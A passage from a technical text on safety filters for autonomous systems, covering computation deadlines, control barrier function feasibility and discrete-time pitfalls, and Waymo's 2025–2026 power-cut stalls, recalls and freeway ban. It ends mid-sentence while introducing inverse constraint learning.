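A filter must finish its online computation before the control cycle ends, and its average computing time is a poor guide to whether it will. Suppose the vehicle approaching the wall has a cycle of 0.1 s, and its check takes 20 ms in 999 of every 1,000 cycles and 300 ms in the other. The average is just over 20 ms, about a fifth of the time available. But the vehicle makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it misses about 36 deadlines an hour.

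One of those misses might happen when the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s, 12.3 m from the wall, and has to start braking. The command arrives 0.2 s late, so the vehicle covers another 2.4 m before braking and hits the wall at about 5 m/s. A filter that finished on time but wrongly let the vehicle hold its speed for two more cycles would cause the same crash.

### Worst-case execution time

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on a given processor, whatever its inputs and whatever else the processor is doing. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain why this is hard to determine in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*. Modern processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories and overlap the execution of instructions, so the same program's run time can vary widely. The distribution of run times often has a long tail of rare, very slow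 runs that tests can easily miss. Companies often measure run times and add a margin, such as 50% spare processor capacity, without knowing where the system would become unsafe.

Designing for the slowest run wastes capacity. The engineer could lengthen the cycle to 300 ms so that even the slowest check finishes, but the processor would be idle about 93% of the time. The vehicle could also take fewer actions, because it would need 15.6 m instead of 13.2 m to hold 12 m/s safely.

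Xu and colleagues propose accepting some missed deadlines and calculating how far the misses can push the system off its intended path. A designer might require, for example, that at least eight of every ten checks finish on time. In a missed cycle, the controller commonly repeats its last action or sets the action to zero. The vehicle then holds its speed or coasts, so it keeps approaching the wall at 12 m/s. If it can miss two deadlines in a row, it still needs 15.6 m to hold its speed safely, so tolerating misses here reduces the processor capacity needed but not the distance.

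### Response time and following distance

In traffic, slow computation lengthens the minimum following distance. In the motorway example, with two cars at 30 m/s and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s², raising the follower's response time from 0.5 to 1 s increases the minimum distance from 39 to 60 m, because the follower covers 31 m instead of 15 m before it brakes and is going slightly faster by then. A car 50 m behind another has to brake if its software takes 1 s to respond, but could also hold its speed or accelerate if the software took 0.5 s. If every car kept the minimum distance, the slower response would cut the lane's capacity from about 2,450 cars an hour to 1,660.

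Each extra 0.1 s of response time adds about 4 m to the gap, so making the filter 5 ms faster would shorten it by only 20 cm. The response time also includes sensing, recognition, planning, communication and the delay in the brakes. *Physical AI* adds up these stages and requires the probability that their total exceeds the physical deadline to be below a chosen limit.

### When the optimisation fails

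Many safety filters solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. According to *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025), the solver may miss the deadline or make numerical errors. A solver used in an aircraft must also be certified for every possible flight condition, which is difficult.

If the solver does not finish, the filter can apply the fallback that it verified when it allowed the previous action. The vehicle in the opening example would therefore brake at the deadline and stop 0.3 m short of the wall, even though the new check took 300 ms. Full braking during the 0.2 s delay would slow the vehicle by 1.2 m/s, and passengers might find this uncomfortable 36 times an hour. The fallback also has to run separately from the solver, so that a stalled calculation cannot block it.

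The problem may also have no solution, even in a state from which the system can avoid failure. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five rules. In metres and seconds, a vehicle is 3 m from a limit, approaching it at 2.8 m/s, and can brake at no more than 2 m/s². One rule requires it to stay at least one second of travel from the limit, which it just satisfies. But the barrier condition for that rule requires braking at 2.6 m/s², so the filter finds no permissible action, even though full braking would stop the vehicle within 2 m without breaking any of the five rules. If the software then passed on the controller's request, it could turn a safe state into a collision. Softening the barrier condition, as described earlier, would produce an answer but would not guarantee safety.

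Mousavi and colleagues show how to rule out such failures before deployment for linear systems. If several rules constrain the same combination of actions, each sets a lower or upper bound on a single number. The filter has a solution if the highest lower bound, including the actuator's own limit, does not exceed the lowest upper bound. An offline calculation checks this for a whole region of states and selects values of γ that make it true. In the example, they first made two of the barrier conditions stricter. The filter then always had a solution, but the region no longer included the problem state, from which the vehicle could have stopped.

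### What happens between checks

A barrier condition limits how fast the safety margin h can decrease at every instant, but a computer checks the condition only once per cycle and holds the action until the next check. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the guarantee strictly requires the filter to solve its optimisation infinitely fast.

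Suppose an engineer sets γ to 20 per second for the vehicle with a 0.1 s cycle. At 12 m/s and 12.6 m from the wall, the filter allows it to hold its speed. By the next check it is 11.4 m away and needs 12 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even though it has passed every check. A γ below 10 per second would have made it brake earlier. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) instead derives a maximum interval between checks that keeps the system safe.

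A smaller γ does not help when the action has no immediate effect on the margin. For the vehicle, h shrinks at a rate of v(1 + a/6), which is zero when the vehicle is stationary, whatever acceleration a the controller requests. The filter therefore allows full acceleration even when the vehicle is parked 1 cm from the wall. A continuous filter would intervene as soon as the vehicle moved, but one that checks every 0.1 s lets it travel up to 1.5 cm first, which is enough to reach the wall.

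Brunke and colleagues produced this failure on a Crazyflie, a 33 g drone, with a filter that ran every 0.167 s. The controller requested slightly too little thrust, so the drone sank, and the filter had to keep its height and vertical speed within an elliptical safe set. When the vertical speed was near zero, the filter had almost no influence. The thrust jumped between 14% below and 37% above the level needed to hover, and the drone left the safe set. A simulated version that checked every millisecond also left its safe set, so faster computation alone does not reliably prevent the failure.

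They tested three repairs on the drone:

- They added a penalty that pulls the filter towards hovering wherever its influence fades. The drone stayed in the safe set, and the jumps in thrust shrank to about 2% of its weight.
- They rotated the safe set, so that the drone passed through the states where the filter has no influence while the controller's request was still harmless. This removed the jumps, but an engineer has to verify the rotated set again.
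- They replaced the ellipse with a shape bounded by five straight lines, on which the filter always has some influence. The drone briefly left the new set but stayed within the original one. This repair gave up a large part of the original safe set.

The filter could instead predict the margin at the end of the cycle and constrain that, but Brunke and colleagues note that this usually turns the quadratic program into a harder problem that takes longer to solve. Engineers therefore still apply continuous-time rules at fixed intervals. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for a detailed quadrotor model, solving one quadratic program per time step and holding the result until the next.

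### Formulas instead of a solver

With a single barrier, the vehicle doesn't need a solver. The permissible acceleration closest to the requested one is

> a = min(a_requested, 6γh/v − 6),

as long as the vehicle is moving inside its safe set and the request is within its physical limits. This takes a few arithmetic operations, so its running time hardly varies.

With several rules, the formula depends on which of them restrict the action at that moment. For a small system, engineers can work out every case in advance. Wabersich and colleagues did this for an electric motor running at constant speed, whose state consists of two currents. The filter finds which of 127 regions contains the motor's state and applies that region's formula. This took 14.5 to 23.7 µs on average, depending on the setting. Even when it has to search all 127 regions, the filter takes at most 28.04 µs, well within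 the 150 µs cycle. Because the worst case here is close to the average, designing for it wastes little time.

The number of cases grows very quickly with the number of constraints. Mestres and colleagues simulated three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, with 72 constraints on nine control variables. Up to nine constraints can restrict the action at once, which gives tens of billions of possible combinations. Their resource-aware filter first computes the action using the formula for the constraints that restricted it in the previous cycle. It then tests whether the same constraints still apply, and calls the solver only if they don't. The filter called the solver in 112 of 2,000 steps and ran 6.74 times faster on average than one that always used it.

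That speed-up does not solve the deadline problem, because in those 112 steps the filter runs the solver as well as the test, and its slowest cycle is no shorter than before. The method does free the processor for other work most of the time and makes training much faster. Mestres and colleagues used it to train a learner in 4,096 simulated environments at once, where calling a solver for every action would have been too slow.

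Some aircraft limits can be enforced without a solver. In another of their simulations, a short search through the possible combinations replaced the solver, and the filter needed this search in only 8 of 3,000 steps. Mousavi and colleagues went further with a filter that limits roll rate, sideslip and sideways load using two control surfaces. Two of the three limits depend on the same combination of control inputs, so the filter only has to cap two numbers and do some fixed arithmetic. In a 30-second simulation of a nonlinear aircraft, it kept all three quantities within their limits. An earlier formula that covered only two of them let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. The advance certificate applies to a linear model in continuous time, so the simulation is evidence that the filter would work on the real aircraft but does not prove it.

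### Learned stand-ins and special hardware

A neural network can replace the slowest part of the online problem, and its running time is nearly constant. Wabersich and colleagues tested this on a simulated car at 30 km/h, with a filter that had to keep the car within 30 cm of its intended path. The exact filter took 5.95 ms per step, about an eighth of its 50 ms cycle. The version with a network, trained on a million samples, took 5.47 ms, only 8% less, because it had to evaluate the network for 128 possible steering commands. The network also weakens the guarantee, since the car may end up slightly outside the safe set, by an amount that depends on the network's error. The network doesn't seem worth using on that car, but it may be on a cheap processor that can't run a solver.

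Special hardware can speed up calculations without approximating them, but moving data to and from it takes time. *Physical AI* reports that GRiD, which calculates robot motion on a graphics processor, was up to 7.2 times faster than an ordinary processor, but only 2.5 times faster once data transfers were included. A chip configured for one robot's limbs and joints was 1.9 to 2.9 times faster, including transfers. Such a chip loses much of its value if the robot's design or the algorithm changes.

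### Moving the computation off the vehicle

A car can also send its data to a roadside or cloud server, which saves energy and onboard computing power but adds network delay. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* measures this delay for a car that can plan its path either on board or on a nearby server. In 500 simulation runs, the researchers made an object appear in front of the car and timed how long the car took to react. They used the 99th-percentile reaction time, which 99% of the runs did not exceed. The distances below use the motorway example with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s².

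| Where planning runs | Response time | Minimum distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| In the car | 0.319 s | 32 m |
| On the server, with the car ready to take over | 0.373 s | 34 m |
| On the server | 0.450 s | 37 m |

If the gap is 40 m, the car can leave planning to the server. At 35 m, the server's response would be too slow, but the car could still switch to its own planner in time. The server therefore keeps planning while the car starts its own planner at a low rate, which shortens the switch from 96 to 54 ms. Below 34 m, the car takes over and brakes.

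The researchers tested this in eight drives on public roads in Ulm, using a dedicated 5G network. Seven times, the gap recovered after the car had begun to prepare, so the car avoided an unnecessary switch. Six times, the car had prepared before it had to take over. Four times, the gap became dangerous too suddenly for the car to begin preparing.

The choice of the 99th percentile is questionable. The software runs about ten times a second, so it exceeds the assumed response time about once every ten seconds. The researchers consider this acceptable because the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, will probably be on time. That holds if slow cycles occur independently, but they also note that dense traffic slows the software. Slow cycles may therefore cluster in dense traffic, where the gaps are shortest. The percentile also depends on about five of the 500 runs. Whatever value the engineer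 chooses, the car needs an emergency response that works without the network.

### Which machines run out of time

Computing time no longer limits filters for machines with simple models and a moderate number of rules. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the filter by Wabersich and colleagues took 3.4 ms on average in a 100 ms cycle. Small drones can also run barrier filters in flight. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real quadrotor was commanded to fly down a cluttered hallway at 1 m/s. The filter steered it around and over obstacles until it reached a dead end, where it hovered. The barrier value dipped slightly below zero at times, but the drone never violated the original constraints. The paper attributes the dips to modelling errors and changing observations, which a faster processor would not remove.

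A car can evaluate the following-distance formula in almost no time, and the steering filter above was fast enough. The deadline is still a problem for filters that must recompute a safe set or a shield when the surroundings change, such as the dynamic shield by Corsi and colleagues. The time needed for recognition and planning also adds several metres to following distances.

The delays are longest in robots that use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Physical AI* reports that OpenVLA, an open model of this type, took 240 ms per request on a data-centre graphics processor, and that a redesigned version took 73 ms. The redesign also raised output from 4.2 to 109.7 actions per second, mainly because each request now returns several actions. The robot moves more smoothly, but it processes new camera images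 less often than it acts.

Another such model, π0, plans 50 actions at a time. On some robots, it carries out 25 of them over half a second before it plans again. If each plan takes 100 ms to compute, the last of the 25 actions relies on an image that is 0.58 s old. In that time, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves almost 90 cm.

Delays like these can lower performance even when nobody is in the way. When researchers compressed OpenVLA to 8 bits per parameter to save memory, its success rate on real robot tasks fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. With 4 bits, which is less precise, the success rate was 71.9%. The researchers attribute the 8-bit version's drop to its slower speed.

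A common remedy is to put a small, fast network below the large one to correct each action using the latest observation. In one experiment with four fast-moving real tasks, this raised the number of successes from 50 to 116 out of 120, although the system also had further training. Another method, A2C2, leaves the large network unchanged and adds only the correction. In simulated tasks with delays, it had a success rate 23 percentage points higher than a method that only smooths the transition between plans.

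A safety filter can also run at this lower level and check every action against limits on joint speed or contact force within milliseconds. But if the requirement is to keep a hot pan away from a child, the filter needs the child's position, and it can't respond to the child's movements faster than the robot's vision system updates that position.

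## Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026: missing cases, cautious defaults and withdrawn services

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, traffic recordings and single machines. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has thousands of cars on public roads, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company must report safety defects to the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can follow its failures in unusual detail.

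Outsiders can't see inside the software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer also uses AI, checks every plan against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a plan breaks one. The layer is therefore a safety filter, but Waymo does not publish how much of the required behaviour its engineers write by hand and how much the software learns.

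Philip Koopman, who co-wrote the study of worst-case following distances described earlier, blames the failures on learning. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports his view that Waymo has had trouble with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to "end-to-end" AI, which learns from examples. But Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety standard. Both may be right, since a car can learn most of its driving and still have a separate check. The failures show that some required behaviour was missing or wrong, but not whether a written rule or a learned one was at fault.

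### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns to cross. A car could also send staff a request to confirm its decision before it moved. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

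That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reports that city officials later cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections and that Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to help its whole fleet. The fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

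Fire engines and buses got stuck behind stalled Waymo cars. In SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026), a city supervisor complains that the cars hindered emergency vehicles on their way to the substation. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo admitted its cars had blocked emergency vehicles in a "small number" of cases, but refused at a state hearing in January to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret. During the outage, Waymo eventually paused the service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

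A simple calculation shows how a check can be harmless for years and then fail. Suppose that each request takes one person one minute to answer, that 70 people are available, and that each car reaches a dark signal after every ten minutes of driving. With 100 cars, staff receive about nine requests a minute and answer them immediately, so about nine cars are standing still at any moment. With 700 cars, about 64 are. With 1,000 cars, requests arrive faster than 70 people can answer them, and the queue grows until the cars still driving send only 70 requests a minute. By then about 300 cars are standing still, each for more than four minutes per signal. Increasing the fleet by 43%, from 700 to 1,000 cars, therefore almost quintuples the number standing still. Real requests come in bursts, so queues would start to form with fewer cars than this calculation implies.

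Each car was in a safe set, since it was stationary and touching nothing. Together, however, many cars blocked the streets, which a check on one car's actions can't detect. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes where the overload occurred, but the cars were designed to ask and wait for an answer, and this design assumed that someone would answer quickly. The assumption was reasonable when cars asked at different times, but a power cut made them all ask at once.

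The fallback policy was also poor. A car that can't continue its trip should reach a state the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the standard that defines the term to set a minimum level of safety for that state, and doubts that a car should count as highly automated if it pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A system that treats each car as independent may be slow to clear such a jam, because certain cars have to move before others can.

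It is less clear whether the cars could reach the staff. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, but Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog, which could form only if requests were getting through. Both may have happened, in different places or at different times. A lost connection would strengthen Smith's point, because the car would then need a fallback that works without help from staff.

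Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which makes the rule more permissive. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, instead wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff could handle more requests for help, but a company would have to pay people who are idle except in an emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on police and firefighters to move its disabled cars, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*.

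### Five recalls in a year

The cars had a rule for the power cut, but it failed when many cars applied it at once. In other cases, the right response was missing or something else overrode it. The table lists five recalls that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. None required a garage visit, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and can change its software or operating area remotely.

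| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Interim remedy | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | None | Complete by 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Avoid places and weather with a high flood risk | In development when Waymo filed |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Restrict freeway driving | Complete by 29 June 2026 |
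| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips | Still in development at the end of November |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off although an officer had signalled stop | None | Complete by 6 November 2026 |

The counts are high because one gap in the software affects every car that runs it.

### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped, but some then set off again too early. The cars also had a rule to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. The two rules had not clashed in this way until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Once the release had reached most of the fleet in mid-September,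 some cars calculated that they were blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to make room.

This is a ranking error in a rulebook of the kind described earlier. Making room ranked above staying put, which did no visible harm as long as the cars rarely classified themselves as in the way. A change in prediction exposed the error, so a review of the rules alone would have found nothing new. Waymo's update reversed the order.

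Waymo dates the first such incident to 22 September 2025 and knows of 12 related citations. By 5 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year and Atlanta's schools had counted six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The Austin district told the regulator that in one incident a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to a letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

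Reversing the order did not stop the violations, so there must have been at least one other cause. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the violations had happened after Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

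### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the creek swept the car away and crews recovered it four days later. Another empty car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

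Here the car recognised the hazard but responded too weakly. Slowing down is enough for a puddle but not for a flood, so a rule has to distinguish them, probably by depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. A threshold set too high would let cars drive into water deep enough to carry them away, while one set too low would make them stop on wet roads after heavy showers, and a stationary car on a fast road is also a hazard. This may be why Waymo restricted the cars' operation the same day but had no final remedy when it filed the recall. NHTSA replied that the company would have to amend its report to describe one.

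### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the Bay Area cars may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possible cause is another ranking error, in which a car might break the rule against crossing cones in order to leave a blocked lane.

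The update improved recognition, raised the priority of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, and *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return to Bay Area freeways. Eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo narrowed the cars' scope of operation on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. None of the 11 events caused a collision or injury.

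Also on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a "traffic break" on a freeway in San Francisco. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, officers weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, so that nobody can pass while colleagues clear debris or an accident ahead. No sign announces it, and the speed limit is the officers' speed. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California but understood at once to stay behind the officers. An engineer would have to anticipate the case to write a rule for it, as with the unlisted exceptions to German traffic rules.

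Asking for help is not a good default at freeway speeds. A journalist who covers Waymo told KJZZ, in *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), that delay becomes a serious problem when a car asks remote staff for advice at 70 mph. If an answer takes five seconds, the car travels more than 150 m while it waits. In San Francisco the cars could stop and wait for an answer, although this blocked the street. On a freeway, stopping in the lane could itself cause a crash.

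### Officers who direct traffic by hand

The last recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026, described in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. At an intersection where police were directing traffic, a Waymo car detected an officer's signal to stop and stopped at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When they had passed, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* covers what is probably the same crash, which happened in Austin that month at 8 mph, with no reported injuries.

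The difference between the correct rule and the car's behaviour is easy to state in temporal logic. The rule should be "if an officer signals stop, stay stopped until an officer signals go". The car behaved as if the rule were "stay stopped while an officer is visibly signalling stop". The two are equivalent as long as the officer stays in view, so tests with an unobstructed view could not reveal the difference. The correct rule also requires the car to store the last command as a state variable, because what it currently sees isn't enough to decide whether it may go.

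This gap was relatively easy to close. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo knows of no other collision with this cause. Officers can still give commands that the rule doesn't cover, such as directing a car onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive.

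### Narrowing the operational design domain

For the floods and both freeway recalls, Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, the conditions under which its cars operate, so that they would not need the missing rule. Narrowing the domain can take hours, whereas a software remedy for the construction zones took about a month and did not last.

A narrower domain is itself a requirement that works only if the company can tell whether a car is inside it. A ban on all freeway trips is easy to enforce because a map shows where the freeways are, but a ban on freeways where a lane may be closed requires knowing about closures beforehand, and crews sometimes close lanes without notice. The restriction of 6 November seems to have been the second kind, since cars were still using freeways and entering closed lanes three days later. Waymo tightened it on 10 and 11 November. The flood restrictions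 similarly depended on predicting where water would collect, and in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, made the restriction compulsory by banning Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day but continued tests with specialists at the wheel. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company was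 still working on a remedy.

This is conservatism, in the sense used earlier, applied to a whole road network. Nearly all freeway trips were uneventful, but the ban stops them along with the few that were not. Passengers are worse off because losing the freeways can change a trip's route, length and price, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out. Trips that move to city streets also carry some risk, because those streets have more pedestrians and junctions.

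Waymo has not always accepted a narrower domain. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that, after the school bus incidents, the Austin school district asked the company to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, according to Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Stopping service during those hours would have been simple to enforce but very conservative, because it would have removed just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours, when a car meets a stopped school bus on only a small share of its trips. But the later violations suggest that the district was right to doubt the software fix.

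### What the crash record shows

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. In December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR notes that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. By November 2026, the company's figures were 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the Los Angeles Times found that the crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

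If these figures are roughly right, people who switch from a human driver to a Waymo car are much less likely to suffer a serious injury. The recalls do not change that, because the company's mileage includes the missed school buses, floods and closures, which together produced few collisions. This may be partly because the cars could still avoid people and objects after the specific rule had failed, as Waymo argued in its school bus filing.

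The record is weaker evidence about the missing cases, because an average over 200 million miles consists mostly of ordinary driving and the cars have spent far less time on freeways than on city streets. The failures are also not independent. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually reads it correctly, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in one day. The average hardly reflects the risk to a road worker behind those cones. The DMV's decision to ban freeway driving and leave the city service alone is consistent with both the overall record and these failures.

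### How regulators write the requirement

Regulators, like engineers, can either write limits that anyone can measure or describe the result they want and ask for evidence.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020 for cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, contains many measurable limits. At 60 km/h, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle in front. With the parameters from the motorway example, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require about 30 m at that speed if the car guarantees braking at 4 m/s², and 17 m if it guarantees 6. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

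> v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. The regulation measures this time when the other vehicle is 30 cm over the lane marking, and requires that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The first term comes from the same braking formula as for the vehicle and the wall, and the second allows for a delay. For a car at 60 km/h and an intruder at 40 km/h, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m.

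A manufacturer can design for these numbers, and an inspector can check them on a test track with two cars and a measuring system. But regulators have to keep amending such precise rules. The first version covered speeds only up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in June 2022 allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. The regulation also has a general clause against causing foreseeable and preventable collisions, but its detailed limits cover only listed manoeuvres. A car could meet all of these limits and still lose track of an officer hidden behind a lorry.

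On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a general framework for automated driving. It consists of UN Regulation 185, for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Under the framework, manufacturers provide a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The system should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

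This standard covers dark signals, floods and traffic breaks without naming them, so regulators need not amend it for each new case. The manufacturer must instead find the cases, produce the evidence and persuade an authority, without knowing beforehand how much evidence will be enough. This favours companies with a long record. Axios similarly says that the standards Waymo promotes suit a company with 15 years of testing. Inspectors need enough expertise to find flaws in an argument written by people who know the system far better, and two authorities may judge the same argument differently.

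They also have to decide what a competent and careful driver would do. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the school bus recall, and the company's safety chief told KSAT that the updated cars did better than human drivers. But the human average includes people who drive past the stop arm, which a competent and careful driver would not do, so a car could do better than the average and still not meet the UN standard.

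For California to lift the freeway ban, Waymo has to demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has announced no number of closures that the cars must handle correctly. Such a demonstration can mislead both Waymo and the DMV. After the incidents in May, Waymo made corrections and returned to the freeways, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

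## Learning the requirement instead of writing it

Engineers can write rules only for cases that someone has thought of. The alternative is to let the machine learn what is unsafe from examples, such as recordings of careful drivers, labelled pictures of accidents or corrections from users.

### The argument for learned safety

The case for learning combines the three costs of explicit requirements:

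1. Explicit safety requirements are hard to write.
2. Enforcing them forbids actions that are in fact safe.
3. Checking them takes computing time in every control cycle.
4. A system that learns safety from examples avoids all three costs.

Researchers who work on learning often start from the premise that safety requirements are hard to write by hand. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot waiter that must not spill what is on its tray. The limits depend on its speed, the distribution of weight, its surroundings and the customer, because some diners are comfortable with a robot a foot away and others are not. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) object that a safety filter restricts exploration so much that a complex robot may never discover efficient behaviour, and that the filter usually has to solve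 an optimisation problem at every control step.

A requirement to avoid spills is clearly hard to write explicitly. Following distance is less hard, because physics gives the formula and people only have to agree on the numbers. Most real filters block some safe actions along with the unsafe ones. Learning the requirement can help only with the safe actions, since every safe system has to avoid the unsafe ones, and a perfect filter would already allow every safe action. The amount of online computation depends on the filter. A car can check its following distance in a few arithmetic operations, while a shield that has to change with the surroundings can take seconds to update.

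Most of the argument therefore rests on the fourth premise, and whether that premise holds depends on what the system learns and what still has to run after learning.

### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning infers safety requirements from the behaviour of people who already act safely. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. It is hard to write a formula for such terrain, but a skilled driver can show which routes are safe. The algorithm receives the driver's trajectories and the reward the driver was pursuing, such as a short journey. It looks for behaviour that would have earned more reward but that the driver avoided, and infers that this behaviour is unsafe.

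It does this by alternating between two steps. Let r_k be the reward in task k, c a cost that is high in unsafe states, δ the total cost allowed, and J(π, f) the expected total of f when the system follows policy π.

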